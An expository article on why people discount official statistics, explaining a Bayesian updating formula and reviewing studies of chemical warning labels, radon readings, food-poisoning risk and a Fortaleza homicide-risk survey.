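# Why people discount official statistics: source credibility, information quality and the revision of beliefs

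## What it means to discount a statistic

An official statistic is a figure about a population that a government or a public statistical agency publishes, such as a homicide rate, an inflation rate or the yearly number of cases of a disease. People who hear one usually already have a belief about the same thing. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 10% chance of catching a certain disease in the coming year, then hears from her health ministry that the official figure is 2%. She might adopt the 2%, settle somewhere in between, or stay at 10%. If she stays at 10%, she is a non-updater, a person whose stated belief is the same before and after receiving the statistic.

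To study how people use official figures, economists and psychologists often run information experiments, in which they give randomly chosen people a fact and measure how their beliefs or choices change. Trust in the publisher is an obvious factor to examine because it varies so much. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) cites a 2009 European Commission survey in which only 44% of respondents tended to trust official statistics such as the growth and inflation rates. In Britain in 2023, 87% of survey respondents who expressed a view said they trusted the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the country's main statistical agency. But only about a fifth of the households approached took part, and Rodgers (2026) points out in *Trust and official statistics* that people who trust the ONS may have been more willing to answer.

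### The updating rule

The woman's 10% is her prior, the belief she holds before she receives the statistic. Her posterior is what she believes afterwards. The weight she gives the statistic is how far she moves from her prior towards it, as a share of the distance between the two. The weight is 0 if she ignores the figure and 1 if she adopts it. Here the distance is 8 percentage points, so if she comes down to 6%, she has moved 4 points and the weight is 0.5.

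Studies of risk perception mostly work with one formula for the posterior, which goes back to a study of chemical workers by Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*:

posterior = (γp + ξs) / (γ + ξ)

Here p is the prior and s is the statistic. Gamma (γ) is the precision of the prior, and xi (ξ) is the precision that the receiver grants the statistic. Precision is the number of observations that a belief or figure is worth as evidence.

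The formula follows from Bayes's rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, if the prior is a beta distribution. Costa and Carvalho (2015) derive it in *Modeling Bayesian Updating with many Non-Updaters*. A beta distribution is a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, which here act like counts of past cases, with α people who fell ill and β who stayed well. The person's best guess is α/(α + β), and γ is the total, α + β. The statistic counts as ξ more imagined cases, n₁ ill and n₀ well, and s is the share who are ill. Combining the two sets of cases gives (α + n₁)/(α + β + n₁ + n₀), which is the formula above in different notation.

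Let γ be 20, so that the woman's prior belief counts as much as watching 20 people for a year and seeing 2 of them fall ill. Suppose the ministry's figure is worth 180 observations, judging by its published margin of error. If she takes that at face value, she adds 3.6 cases among 180 people, for a total of 5.6 cases in 200, and her posterior is 2.8%. She has moved 7.2 of the 8 percentage points between her prior and the ministry's figure, so the figure has a weight of 0.9. If she distrusts the ministry and counts its figure as only 5 observations, she adds 0.1 cases among 5 people, for a total of 2.1 cases in 25. Her posterior is then 8.4%, and the figure's weight is 0.2.

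In general the weight equals ξ/(γ + ξ), so it depends only on the ratio of ξ to γ. Discounting a statistic means giving it less weight than its stated precision would justify. The distrustful woman does this by giving the statistic a weight of 0.2, when its margin of error would justify 0.9.

The number 180 keeps the arithmetic easy. Many real official statistics rest on thousands of survey interviews or on registers that cover millions of people. If sampling error were the only concern, such a statistic would outweigh almost any prior belief. So when people's revised beliefs stay well short of the statistic, either they think it is much weaker evidence than its publisher does, or they take it as good evidence about the country but weak evidence about themselves.

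### Six reasons for a small revision

People may revise their beliefs only slightly after seeing a statistic because they doubt the source's competence or honesty, the figure is outdated or imprecise, a population average doesn't seem to apply to them, they already hold a firm belief, or they don't understand or pay attention to the number. Only doubts about competence and honesty concern perceived credibility, which is how far people think the source is able and willing to report the truth.

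A ministry might miscount because its clinics keep poor records, or it might count correctly and publish a lower figure. British statistical bodies have long distinguished between these two problems. Rodgers quotes the Statistics Commission, a former watchdog, which in 2008 named "quality and probity" as the two components of trustworthiness. Probity is the assurance that nobody has altered, hidden or delayed the numbers to suit a policy. The public seems to make much the same distinction. In the 2023 British survey, the most common reasons for trusting the ONS were that it has no vested interest (63%) and that it has expertise (56%).

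In that survey, 49% of those asked why they distrusted the ONS or its figures said that politicians misrepresent the figures, and 45% said that the figures do not tell the whole story. The complaint about politicians concerns the people who pass the figures on, so it could lower ξ for an unemployment rate heard in a minister's speech without lowering it for the same rate on the agency's own website. Trust in a source can also fall because of what it has just reported. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) gives the example of a person who hears someone say that the Earth is flat and then trusts the speaker less.

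Information quality is how accurate, recent and relevant to the receiver a figure is, regardless of who reports it. A disease rate from eight years ago deserves a low ξ even if it comes from a ministry the woman trusts completely. According to Costa and Carvalho, Smith and Johnson found in a 1988 study of radon in homes that information that was neither recent nor relevant to the individual had no significant effect on perceived risk.

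Relevance probably matters most for figures about personal risk. The woman may accept that 2% of the population catches the disease but have a parent and two brothers who caught it. Viscusi (1989), in *Prospective Reference Theory*, modelled people as treating stated probabilities as imperfect information. *Dinner with Bayes* (Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2015) gives two possible explanations: people may not fully trust the source, or they may think that no risk figure quite applies to their own circumstances. Either would appear in the formula as a low ξ. A survey study of heart disease, *Risk perception learning and willingness to pay to reduce heart disease risk*, gives some support to the second explanation. It found that people's prior beliefs contained information about themselves that aggregate risk figures lack. Economic averages can also fail to match individual circumstances. In October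 2022 the headline British inflation rate was 11%, while Rodgers gives 12.5% for the poorest tenth of households. A poor family who thought the headline rate was too low for their own shopping was right, even though the statisticians had made no mistake.

A rough way to distinguish doubts about a source's credibility from doubts about a statistic's quality is to ask whether the person would believe the same number from another publisher. Suppose a woman discounts an eight-year-old figure from a government ministry. If she would believe it from a university hospital, she distrusts the ministry; otherwise, she doubts the figure itself.

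A firm prior has nothing to do with the statistic. If the woman has a γ of 720 instead of 20, because she is a nurse who has seen many patients, and she grants the ministry its full 180 observations, her posterior is (72 + 3.6)/900, which is again 8.4%. By the definition above, she has discounted nothing. Costa and Carvalho describe a similar result from an experiment by Delavande (2008), who gave 92 female students successive reports on the effectiveness of a fictitious contraceptive. Students with more education and more familiarity with contraception gave more weight to what they already believed. Most students did not revise their beliefs after the first report, and did so only as further ones arrived.

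People may also fail to understand or attend to a statistic, in which case they have not judged the source or the figure. Cavallo and colleagues note that people may treat an official inflation rate as imprecise simply because they do not know how precise it is. This failure is easy to mistake for distrust because the two often occur in the same people. A report for the ONS, covered by the BBC in *Britons 'misunderstand and distrust economics data'*, found that many Britons had a limited grasp of economic concepts and also distrusted the official data. Even people who trust the source and pay attention may revise their beliefs too little. Psychologists call this conservatism, and *Conservative Updating* (2021) cites work that attributes it to the difficulty of combining several sources of information and to noisy recollection.

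### Correcting a figure instead of shrinking its weight

Someone who suspects a source of dishonesty can give its figures less weight, or can de-bias them, which means correcting them for the suspected distortion and learning from the corrected figures. If the woman believes that the ministry habitually reports 6 percentage points below the truth, she can read its 2% as 8%. In an example from Cavallo and colleagues, a person who thinks the government understates inflation by 10 percentage points should respond to an official rate of 10% much as they would to an unofficial rate of 20%.

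The response can be slightly weaker, because the guess about the distortion is also uncertain. If the woman's guess of 6 points is about as uncertain as the ministry's figure, the corrected figure is worth roughly half as many observations, 90 instead of 180. Her posterior is then (2 + 7.2)/110, or 8.4%, the same estimate that the distrustful woman and the nurse reached. The de-biaser differs from them in how she would respond if the ministry reported a different number.

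| The woman | γ | ξ | Figure she learns from | Posterior if the ministry reports 2% | Posterior if it reports 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the figure at face value | 20 | 180 | as reported | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| distrusts the ministry and shrinks the weight | 20 | 5 | as reported | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| has a firm prior | 720 | 180 | as reported | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| corrects for a suspected 6 points | 20 | 90 | reported figure plus 6 points | 8.4% | 10.0% |

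If the reported figure is 4% rather than 2%, the woman who gives the statistic less weight raises her estimate by only 0.4 points, while the woman who corrects for its bias raises hers by 1.6. The second woman can still learn a good deal from a biased statistic, provided the bias is consistent, but the first learns very little from it.

De-biasing can also mislead a researcher who infers the weight people give a statistic from how far their beliefs move. If the woman suspects that the official 2% is understated by 8 points, she corrects it to 10%, which matches her prior exactly, so her belief doesn't change. The researcher would record a weight of 0, even though she made full use of the figure. If she suspects 12 points, she corrects it to 14% and her belief rises, away from the official number. In the model of Cavallo and colleagues, the receiver revises her belief about the size of the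 distortion at the same time as her belief about inflation, so an initial estimate of 6 points may soon change.

### Reading a small revision

A researcher who sees only that the woman went from 10% to 8.4% cannot conclude that she distrusts the ministry. She may be a nurse, have a family history of the disease, or not have been paying attention. The two middle rows of the table, which both show 8.4%, still match when the reported figure changes, so varying the figure will not separate distrust from a firm prior. The researcher has to vary something else, most simply the name of the publisher. If two randomly chosen halves of a sample hear the same 2% from different sources and one half revises more, the difference is due to the source.

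The small revision also does not show that she reasoned badly. Rheinberger and Hammitt's definition of a consistent response to risk information is lenient. For a person who behaves like the average consumer, the posterior may lie anywhere from the prior to the statistic, inclusive, so not updating at all counts as consistent. For a person who runs more risk than average and whose prior is above the statistic, any posterior at or above the statistic is consistent, even one higher than the prior. The woman's response would have to be rather odd to be inconsistent, such as lowering her estimate to 1% when she knows she is more exposed than most.

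The rule can fairly be criticised as too lenient, because if ξ can take any value, it will excuse almost any stubbornness. Costa and Carvalho accept much of this criticism and prefer to treat non-updaters as sceptics who judged the information too poor to act on, without questioning their rationality. Taken literally, though, the formula gives no revision only when ξ is zero or the figure matches the prior, and a ξ of zero is a very harsh judgement of a national statistics office. Some apparent non-updaters may be rounding. For example, a woman who revises her estimate to 8.4% but answers to the nearest five points will still say 10%. For the rest, whether the scepticism is reasonable depends on facts outside the formula, such as the source's record and how far the person's own case differs from the average.

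Some doubt is normal. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information they received. And if a ministry does falsify its numbers, the woman who ends at 8.4% has judged better than the one who ends at 2.8%. Rodgers quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who similarly argues that the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy" and less in everyone else.

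## Chemical labels, radon readings and food poisoning: when most people revised their beliefs

The updating rule started as an account of how workers learn about danger, and its early tests concerned hazards that people faced at work or at home. In these studies people on average revised their beliefs towards the information, in some cases almost the whole way. None of the researchers could observe trust directly, so the large weights that people gave the information may be evidence that they trust official risk figures, depending on how the researchers calculated those weights.

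### Four labels for chemical workers

Viscusi and O'Connor surveyed 335 workers in the American chemical industry. Each worker marked the danger of his or her job on a line that ran from very safe to dangerous, with the average accident and illness rate in American private industry as a reference point. The researchers converted the mark into a probability and used it as the worker's prior. The workers seem to have started out well informed. Viscusi reports in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* that workers at four chemical plants perceived an accident risk equal to the published accident rate.

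Next, each worker read a label for one chemical and imagined that this chemical would replace the substances they currently worked with. Some labels were for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), a harmless control, and the others were for asbestos, TNT or chloroacetophenone, a tear gas. Then the workers rated the job again. According to Costa and Carvalho's detailed account of the study, the bicarbonate label lowered the ratings significantly and practically removed chemicals from the dangers that workers saw in the job. Workers who read about a hazardous substance gave ratings almost three times as high as before, and the vast majority now considered the job more dangerous than average.

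The workers also said what wage they would want. They wanted more as the risk they perceived rose, until some said they would leave or would not take the job again. These answers were about an imagined job, but the agreement between the risk ratings and the wage demands makes it less likely that workers reported a higher risk just to please the interviewer.

A warning label describes a hazard without giving the chance of an injury. Viscusi and O'Connor therefore could not calculate a worker's weight from that worker's answers alone, since they did not know what figure he or she was moving towards. Instead they compared workers who had read the same label but started from different priors, and fitted a straight line through the answers:

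posterior = a + b × prior

Under the updating rule, the slope b is the weight of the prior, γ/(γ + ξ), and the weight of the label is 1 − b. The intercept a is the label's weight multiplied by s, the risk that workers took the label to imply, so s = a/(1 − b). If the line for asbestos were 0.12 + 0.4 × prior (invented numbers), the label's weight would be 0.6 and the implied risk 20%. A worker who began at 5% would end at 14%, and one who began at 10% would end at 16%, each having moved 60% of the way to 20%. The line shows only that ξ is 1.5 times γ, not how much evidence the label provided in absolute terms.

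If workers had ignored the label, the slope would have been 1 and the intercept 0. If they had relied only on the label, the slope would have been 0. Viscusi and O'Connor found a positive intercept and a clear influence of the prior, so the workers had combined the label with their priors.

However, the slope could fall between 0 and 1 even if every worker believed the label completely, because the second question was about a different job. A worker's total risk includes falls and machinery as well as chemicals, and a new chemical changes only part of it. Workers around dangerous machinery would still report higher risks than their colleagues, whichever chemical the label described. If half of the variation in priors came from such accidents, and it was unrelated to the chemical risk, the slope would be 0.5. A researcher would then record a weight of 0.5 although nobody had discounted the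 label. The bicarbonate result fits this reading well, since the chemical part of the risk almost vanished and the rest remained.

Most workers probably also knew something about these substances already. A person doesn't have to trust a label to believe that TNT explodes or that baking soda is harmless. Viscusi concluded that a warning's effect depended on how much new information it contained. He contrasts the labels with Project Burn Prevention, a fire-safety campaign by the American consumer safety regulator that had negligible effects, he argues, because it told consumers nothing new. In the updating rule, a message that someone has already heard is part of γ and contributes no new observations, so a person who trusts the source entirely may still not respond when the message is repeated.

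### Radon in Maine homes

Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that rises from the soil, collects in buildings and causes lung cancer. Because people breathe most of it at home, American regulators could not control it as they would a factory's emissions, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned to informing householders instead. A radon reading has a great advantage over most official figures on risk because it describes the householder's own house. But the householder still needs data about other people to estimate the chance of getting cancer from that reading.

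Smith and Johnson (1988), in *How Do Risk Perceptions Respond to Information?*, studied households in Maine that received a pamphlet about the health risks of radon and the reading for their own home. People with higher readings came to estimate their risk as higher. According to Costa and Carvalho, households gave the new information about a third as much weight as their initial belief. If that is the ratio of ξ to γ, the weight on the new information is 0.25, so the typical household moved a quarter of the way from its initial belief to the risk implied by the new information.

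Smith and Johnson say their results support a modified Bayesian model, because households' circumstances also affected how they used the information. Recent and relevant information was associated with higher estimates, unlike the old or irrelevant information mentioned earlier. People who had suffered from cancer gave more weight to the reading, and people who had taken steps against radon sensibly thought their risk was lower afterwards. But age and life expectancy had no significant effect. People apparently overlooked these factors, which an epidemiologist would have included because an older person has fewer years left in which to be exposed or to fall ill.

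These results come from only the 117 of 230 households that gave complete answers. Smith and Johnson argued that most of the gaps were in questions about income, background and behaviour, and had little to do with whether someone could give a valid answer about risk. That lessens the concern, but people who answer every question may also be the ones who read pamphlets carefully. If the 113 missing households had all ignored their readings, the average weight across the full sample would be about 0.13, half the estimate. The results therefore support the conclusion that some households learned from their readings, but not a precise figure for how much the average household learned.

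Radon had also been in the news in Maine since the 1970s. Households that had read about it for years would have had firmer priors and learned less from the pamphlet, which may be one reason the weight was fairly low.

### A New York panel and six ways to explain a reading

In a larger study that began in 1986, New York State's energy research agency, NYSERDA, placed three radon monitors in each of about 2,300 homes chosen at random within seven geological areas. Johnson and Fisher (1989) describe the first stage in *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment*. Interviewers questioned the homeowners in the summer, before there were any results. In December the owners received a reading from a monitor that had been in their living area for about two months, along with a booklet explaining the reading, and the interviewers questioned them again. Both times,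 the owners rated the seriousness of their household's radon risk from 1 to 10.

The researchers wrote four booklets with much the same facts. Two were quantitative and gave the likely number of lung cancer cases per 1,000 people at various radon levels, and two were qualitative. In each pair, one booklet had a "command" tone and gave explicit instructions, and the other had a "cajole" tone and encouraged owners to judge for themselves. Other owners received the EPA's official *Citizen's Guide to Radon* or a one-page fact sheet. The researchers assigned the materials at random, except that only homes with very low readings, below one picocurie per litre of air, could get the fact sheet.

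The average rating for radon fell from 4.2 to 3.4. That was the right direction, since readings in the living area averaged only 1.69 picocuries per litre and the EPA's guideline for taking action was 4. But the average rating for hazardous waste also fell, from 4.3 to 3.6, though nobody had told the owners anything about it. Johnson and Fisher believe that the owners' reassurance about radon spread to a similar risk. But people may simply give lower ratings the second time they are asked, and the researchers could not rule that out because the panel had no comparison group of homes without a reading.

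Johnson and Fisher treated each owner's second rating as a weighted average of the first rating and the message the owner took from the reading and the booklet. They estimated a coefficient of 0.294 on the first rating, so the weight on the message was about 0.71. Smith and Desvousges, in *Risk Perception, Learning, and Individual Behavior*, used 783 owners from the same panel and a somewhat different model. They estimated a coefficient of 0.065 for the same revision, so the weight on the message was about 0.94. They also analysed a second revision, after the owners had received readings for a full year.

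| Estimate | Share left to the earlier belief | Weight of the new information |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Johnson, Maine | about 0.75 | about 0.25 |
| Johnson and Fisher, New York, two-month reading | 0.294 | 0.706 |
| Smith and Desvousges, New York, two-month reading | 0.065 | 0.935 |
| Smith and Desvousges, New York, annual readings | 0.448 | 0.552 |

The weights of 0.71 and 0.94 describe the same people and the same event, so no single weight should be taken too literally. Johnson and Fisher mention that theirs came from one of several models they tried. Careless answers could also distort the weights. If many owners had hardly thought about radon before the first interview and picked a rating more or less at random, that rating would predict the next one poorly. Its coefficient would be low, and the message would seem to have had enormous weight.

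The drop in the weight on new information between the two revisions in Smith and Desvousges is more informative, because the updating rule predicts one. An owner who has already absorbed a reading has a firmer belief when the next one arrives. If the owner's total evidence after the first revision is set to 1, 0.065 of it came from the original belief and 0.935 from the new information. If the annual readings were worth another 0.935, the earlier belief should keep a share of 1/1.935, or 0.52. The estimated share was 0.448, which would make the annual readings worth about a third more than the two-month one. That seems plausible for monitors that had been in place for a year. Starting from Johnson and Fisher's coefficient gives a predicted share of 0.59, which is further from the estimate but still implies a drop.

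The annual readings also confirm that people respond mainly to new information. The new figures for the living area averaged 1.34 picocuries, close to the old ones, and had no detectable effect on owners' risk ratings. The basement readings averaged 3.37 picocuries. Owners had not seen a basement figure before, and those with higher readings rated their risk as more serious.

### The booklet mattered more than the number

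Owners could give the message a large weight without paying close attention to the reading, and the explanation accounted for most of the change in their ratings. In Johnson and Fisher's model, each additional picocurie per litre raised the rating by 0.016 units on their scale. The booklet that combined numbers with the cajoling tone lowered it by 0.087 compared with the fact sheet. Switching from the fact sheet to that booklet therefore made as much difference as a change of more than 5 picocuries per litre in the home's actual radon, in a sample whose average was below 2. The figures from Smith and Desvousges give almost the same ratio.

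Johnson and Fisher also found that the message owners seemed to have received implied a risk about ten times as large as technical estimates adjusted for life expectancy and length of exposure. They caution that this calculation, which converts a rating of seriousness into a probability of cancer, needs many assumptions. But Viscusi found a similar overestimate for smoking. Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 42 in 100, which was four to eight times the true risk. He considers their error understandable, since years of publicity had told them that smoking was dangerous without giving them a probability.

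The New York results support that explanation, because the quantitative booklets significantly reduced the gap between perceived and objective risk. The fact sheet left people worse informed and needlessly worried, even though only the safest homes received it. Smith, Desvousges and colleagues (2022), in *Can public information programs affect risk perceptions?*, first circulated in 1988, conclude that officials who say little about a risk to avoid causing alarm may alarm people anyway. *Communicating radon risk effectively*, the team's 1987 interim report, had already found that the fact sheet performed poorly.

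After the annual readings, only the homeowners whose booklet gave commands and no numbers raised their ratings significantly. Smith and Desvousges think that the booklet gave these homeowners little help in adjusting the risk to their own circumstances, so they treated the EPA's guideline of 4 picocuries as a border between safe and unsafe. A basement reading just over the guideline then came as a shock, although the risk at 4.1 is hardly different from the risk at 3.9.

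No booklet was best on every measure, so an agency's choice would have depended on whether it wanted to inform householders or calm them. The qualitative booklet with the cajoling tone produced the most improvement on a quiz about radon, for example, while the EPA's guide and the booklets with the command tone did most to reduce people's wish for further information.

These differences are good evidence that information quality matters. All four experimental booklets came from the same state agency, and the researchers assigned them at random, so prior distrust of the agency cannot explain why one group revised its beliefs more than another. A booklet's tone might have made the agency seem more or less honest, but nobody measured that.

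The panel's first results covered only opinions, because the researchers had discouraged owners from paying for repairs until the annual readings came in. Elsewhere, action was rare. *Radon risk communication research*, a review for people who run state and local programmes, notes their frustration that few people test their homes and few of those with high readings act on them.

### Food poisoning and the average consumer

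Radon readings come from a particular house, but most official risk figures are population averages. In an online experiment published in 2018, Rheinberger and Hammitt studied how people use such an average. Subjects first stated their own risk of catching an illness from food. They then read the average risk in the population and a description of the average consumer's eating habits, and stated their own risk again.

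The description of eating habits matters because a rational person should not always move towards an average. Suppose a woman who avoids raw fish and rare meat puts her yearly risk at 5% and reads that the average is 15%. She thinks her habits halve the danger, so the figure for her is 7.5%. If she gives that figure a weight of 0.8, she ends at 7%. A researcher who measures her progress towards 15% will see a move of 2 points out of 10 and record a weight of 0.2. If she thinks her habits cut the danger to a third, the figure for her is 5%, and she will seem not to have updated even though she fully accepts the official information. She adjusts the average in the same way as someone who suspects the source of dishonesty, but she does not distrust the source.

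About three quarters of Rheinberger and Hammitt's subjects revised their beliefs in a way that the updating rule could explain, though the test was lenient. The rest either ignored the information completely or revised their beliefs in a way that the rule could not explain. Only those who ignored the information behaved as a sceptic normally would, because distrust rarely gives people a reason to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction.

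Numerical skill is a better explanation for both kinds of failure. Rheinberger and Hammitt found that several factors related to it helped to explain who ignored the information and who revised inconsistently. Someone might, for example, put her risk at 10% and be unsure whether "1 in 6" is more or less than that. She could not tell whether to raise or lower her estimate, so she might repeat her first answer to be safe, or guess and revise in the wrong direction. It would be a mistake for a researcher to attribute her answer to distrust, or for a ministry to respond with a campaign about its own integrity.

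But people who struggle with numbers may also be more suspicious of those who publish them, as the British research on economic data suggested. If so, distrust could still help explain why people with low numerical skill revise their beliefs less. To separate the effects of skill and distrust, a researcher would have to measure both in the same people and then compare people of equal skill.

In the New York panel, better-educated homeowners scored higher on the quiz, found their place on a coloured risk chart more accurately and had perceptions closer to the objective risk. The interviewers also asked how easily people worked with numbers, but Johnson and Fisher do not list this among the significant characteristics. People may be poor judges of their own numeracy, or the booklets may have explained the numbers well enough for almost everyone. Johnson and Fisher reject the view that ordinary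 people cannot use probabilities, because homeowners who received probabilities were better at judging the seriousness of their exposure.

The food experiment gives less support to the idea that people adjusted the average to fit their own circumstances. Subjects who took more care in handling and preparing food began with lower estimates of their risk, but their care made no difference to how they revised those estimates. If careful cooks had scaled the official average down, they should have ended with lower estimates than careless cooks who started from the same prior. One possible reason is that the information described what the average consumer eats. A careful cook could compare her diet with the average, but she may not have known how carefully other people prepare their food.

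People in New York may have made such adjustments. One of the quantitative booklets showed owners how to convert a population risk into a risk for their own household. Johnson and Fisher marked answers on the risk chart as right if they matched the population risk for that level of radon. Owners with high readings were more likely to give an answer marked wrong, and Johnson and Fisher suggest that some of them may have chosen a place on the chart that fitted their own risk better than the official one. A smoker or a person who works at home all day would have been justified in doing so.

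### Trust in the source

None of these researchers randomly varied the source while keeping the information the same. Viscusi and O'Connor varied the substance on the label. Smith and Johnson gave households their own readings, and Rheinberger and Hammitt gave subjects a population average. The New York panel came closest, because owners were randomly assigned either the EPA's guide or a booklet from the state agency's study. In Johnson and Fisher's model, the EPA's guide lowered ratings by 0.037 compared with the fact sheet, and the four other booklets lowered them by 0.028 to 0.087. The guide's effect was therefore within the range for booklets that all had the same origin, and there is no sign that the EPA's name made a large difference.

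But that comparison is a weak test of credibility. The EPA's guide differed in text and layout as well as publisher, and the radon reading came from the state's own study whichever booklet accompanied it. An owner who distrusts the government also has little reason to trust one agency more than another. To isolate the effect of the source, the study would have had to send out the same booklet under different publishers' names.

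The weights are some evidence of credibility, but weaker evidence than they seem. If people moved 71% of the way to a message, they must have given it some credence. But the weight depends only on the ratio of ξ to γ, and few people have a firm opinion about a gas they cannot see or smell. If an owner's prior was worth 2 observations, a message worth only 5 would have produced that weight. An owner could consider the agency's information rather flimsy and still revise a great deal, because he or she had nothing better to go on.

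The people in these studies may also have been more trusting than most. The New York owners had let a state agency put monitors in their houses. Johnson and Fisher's correction for how the sample was selected was statistically significant, which suggests that participants rated the risk differently from other homeowners. Safety+Health's *Chemical industry workers resigned to risks* reports on seven small focus groups. Workers in these groups complained that they could not trust their health advisers, and they tended to get their information from informal sources instead. Some of the 335 chemical workers in the earlier survey may have felt the same way, but comparing four labels would not have revealed it.

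Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, treats disbelief as only one of several reasons why warnings fail. People may also not read a warning, not understand it, forget it, or be too confident that they can avoid the danger. He cites a study in which only 69–74% of patients who received a leaflet with a prescription drug claimed to have read it. Subjects in an experiment presumably pay more attention than patients at a pharmacy, but even a modest amount of skimming would account for many of the people who ignored the food-safety information. When people read and understand a warning but still don't believe it, Viscusi blames the warning for lacking credibility.

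In the New York case, at least, some discounting was reasonable even if the source was honest. The first monitors measured radon for about two months in winter, and the state's study was partly intended to find out whether such a short test could stand in for a whole year. The two-month readings in the living area averaged 1.69 picocuries per litre, and the annual ones averaged 1.34. An owner who took the first figure as the year's exposure would typically have overestimated it by about a quarter.

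## Fortaleza, Brazil: 95% kept their estimate after hearing the homicide rate

Between 1 October 2011 and 19 January 2012, 20 interviewers in Fortaleza, a large city in north-eastern Brazil, asked residents to estimate their chance of being murdered within twelve months, read them the official homicide rate, and asked whether they wanted to change their answers. About 95% did not, although the average answer was 943 times the official rate. In the studies of chemical labels, radon and food poisoning, by contrast, most people revised their beliefs at least a little.

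Carvalho, André and Costa (2023), in *Individual Updating of Subjective Probability of Homicide Victimization*, argue that the residents who kept their estimates were sceptical but rational, and found the information too poor, or its source too doubtful, to justify a new answer. The survey supports this explanation less than it seems to, partly because nobody asked the residents whether they believed the figure.

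### The survey

The interviewers spoke to 4,030 people from all 116 districts of the city. Most had low incomes and had not finished elementary school, so the interviewers began with a short lesson on probability, using a coin toss and balls in a box. They then asked each person to estimate the chance of being a victim of homicide in Fortaleza in the next 12 months, and the chance of being robbed. Slightly more than a quarter did not know the answer to the homicide question or did not respond to it, which left 2,885 valid answers.

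Next, the interviewer read out a Ministry of Justice figure. In 2009, a person in Fortaleza had a 0.037% probability of being a homicide victim, or 37 homicides for every 100,000 inhabitants. The interviewer also gave the robbery rate, 0.96%, and then asked whether the respondent wanted to change the first answers and, if so, to what. All of this took less than a couple of minutes in a general household survey that covered many other topics.

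The average prior estimate for homicide was 34.91%. Even the lowest was 1%, or 27 times the official rate, so everyone had a reason to revise downwards. Only 127 people did, and their average estimate fell from 39.55% to 2.64%, about 93% of the way to the official rate. The other 2,758 kept their estimates. Across the whole sample, the average estimate fell by only 1.6 percentage points, a weight of about 0.05 on the official rate, although almost nobody revised by that amount.

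| | All 2,885 respondents | The 127 who changed |
|---|---|---|
| Average first answer | 34.9% | 39.6% |
| Average final answer | 33.3% | 2.6% |
| Average age | 38.6 | 34.0 |
| Women | 53% | 54% |
| Interviewer educated beyond high school | 83% | 91% |
| Interviewer of the same sex | 77% | 93% |
| Average rating of local police work (1 = excellent, 5 = terrible) | 2.95 | 2.99 |

### Two decisions instead of one

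Viscusi and O'Connor could fit a straight line to the chemical workers' answers because most of the workers had changed their estimates. If the Fortaleza answers were plotted the same way, with the prior on the horizontal axis and the posterior on the vertical, 2,758 points would lie exactly on the diagonal and the other 127 near the bottom. Judging by the published averages, an ordinary regression through both groups would have a slope of roughly 0.94, so a researcher would conclude that residents gave the official rate a weight of 0.06. That weight would be slightly too high for the people who ignored the rate and far too low for the people who nearly adopted it.

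Dropping everyone who kept their answer would cause a different problem, selection bias. Suppose trusting people are more likely to change their answers and more likely to go all the way to the official rate. The 127 who changed would then be disproportionately trusting, and a regression on them would exaggerate how far the others would have moved if persuaded to change. It could also hide the effect of age. If older people are generally warier, the few who do change are unusually trusting for their age, so they will resemble the younger people who changed.

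Carvalho and colleagues therefore treat the response as two decisions, whether to change the estimate and by how much. Their first model is a modified Tobit, a type of regression for data in which many observations are at a limit. For example, many households spend nothing on cars in a given year, though some of them are much closer to buying one than others. A Tobit assumes that spending depends on an unobserved inclination to buy, which can fall below zero even though spending cannot.

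In the Fortaleza version, the unobserved quantity is a latent posterior:

latent posterior = k × prior + effects of the respondent and interviewer + random error

reported posterior = the smaller of the prior and the latent posterior

A person with a prior of 30% reports 20% if their latent posterior is 20%, but stays at 30% if it is 45%. The model rules out upward revisions because every prior was above the official rate, so a rational respondent would have had no reason to raise their estimate.

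Standard software requires the same limit for everyone, but here each person's limit is their own prior. Costa (2015), in the master's dissertation that was the study's earliest version, had solved this by modelling the reduction (prior minus posterior) instead of the posterior. The reduction is zero for everyone who kept their answer and positive for everyone who changed, so the limit is zero for all. The estimated effect of the prior on the reduction is 0.502, so k is 1 − 0.502, or 0.498. Since k is less than 1, the latent posterior rises more slowly than the prior, and people with high priors are more likely to change. If k were greater than 1, people would be less likely to change the further they were from the official rate.

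The estimates also show that the latent posterior cannot be an actual posterior probability. For a respondent with average values on every predictor, it is about 222%, whereas a Bayesian's posterior should lie between the prior and the statistic. The latent posterior is better read as a score for reluctance to change. The Tobit also fits the size of the changes badly. It implies that small reductions should be the most common, because more people should fall just short of their limit than far short of it. But nobody who changed ended above 15%, so anyone who started at 60% and changed came down by at least 45 points.

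The second model, a two-tiered hurdle model, separates the decisions completely. A logit or probit estimates the probability that a person changes their estimate, and an ordinary regression then estimates the posterior among those who changed. Each equation has its own coefficients, so a characteristic can make people more willing to change without affecting their posterior if they do. That suits the Fortaleza answers better. But the regression uses only the people who changed (121, after excluding a few with missing data), so it cannot show what posteriors the others would have given if they had changed.

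### Who changed

The best predictor of change was whether the interviewer and respondent were of the same sex. In the logit equation, the odds of changing were about 6.5 times as high for same-sex pairs. In simple percentages, about 5% of people in same-sex pairs changed their answer, against just over 1% in mixed pairs. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that men may consider only other men reliable and that women may feel more comfortable with women. They relate this to homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other.

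About 5% of people changed their estimate when the interviewer had studied beyond high school, compared with about 2% when the interviewer had not, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among those who changed, people with a more educated interviewer gave final estimates 4.2 points lower, and the statistical evidence for this difference was much stronger. The respondents' own education made no significant difference.

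Older people were less likely to change their estimate, with each extra decade of age lowering the odds by about 18%. A first estimate that was 10 points higher raised the chance of changing by only 0.3 percentage points, a small effect given that first estimates ranged from 1% to 98%. Among people who did change, the first estimate had little effect on the final one, with each extra 10 points adding 0.23 points. Their final estimate was also about half a point higher for each step down in their rating of the local police.

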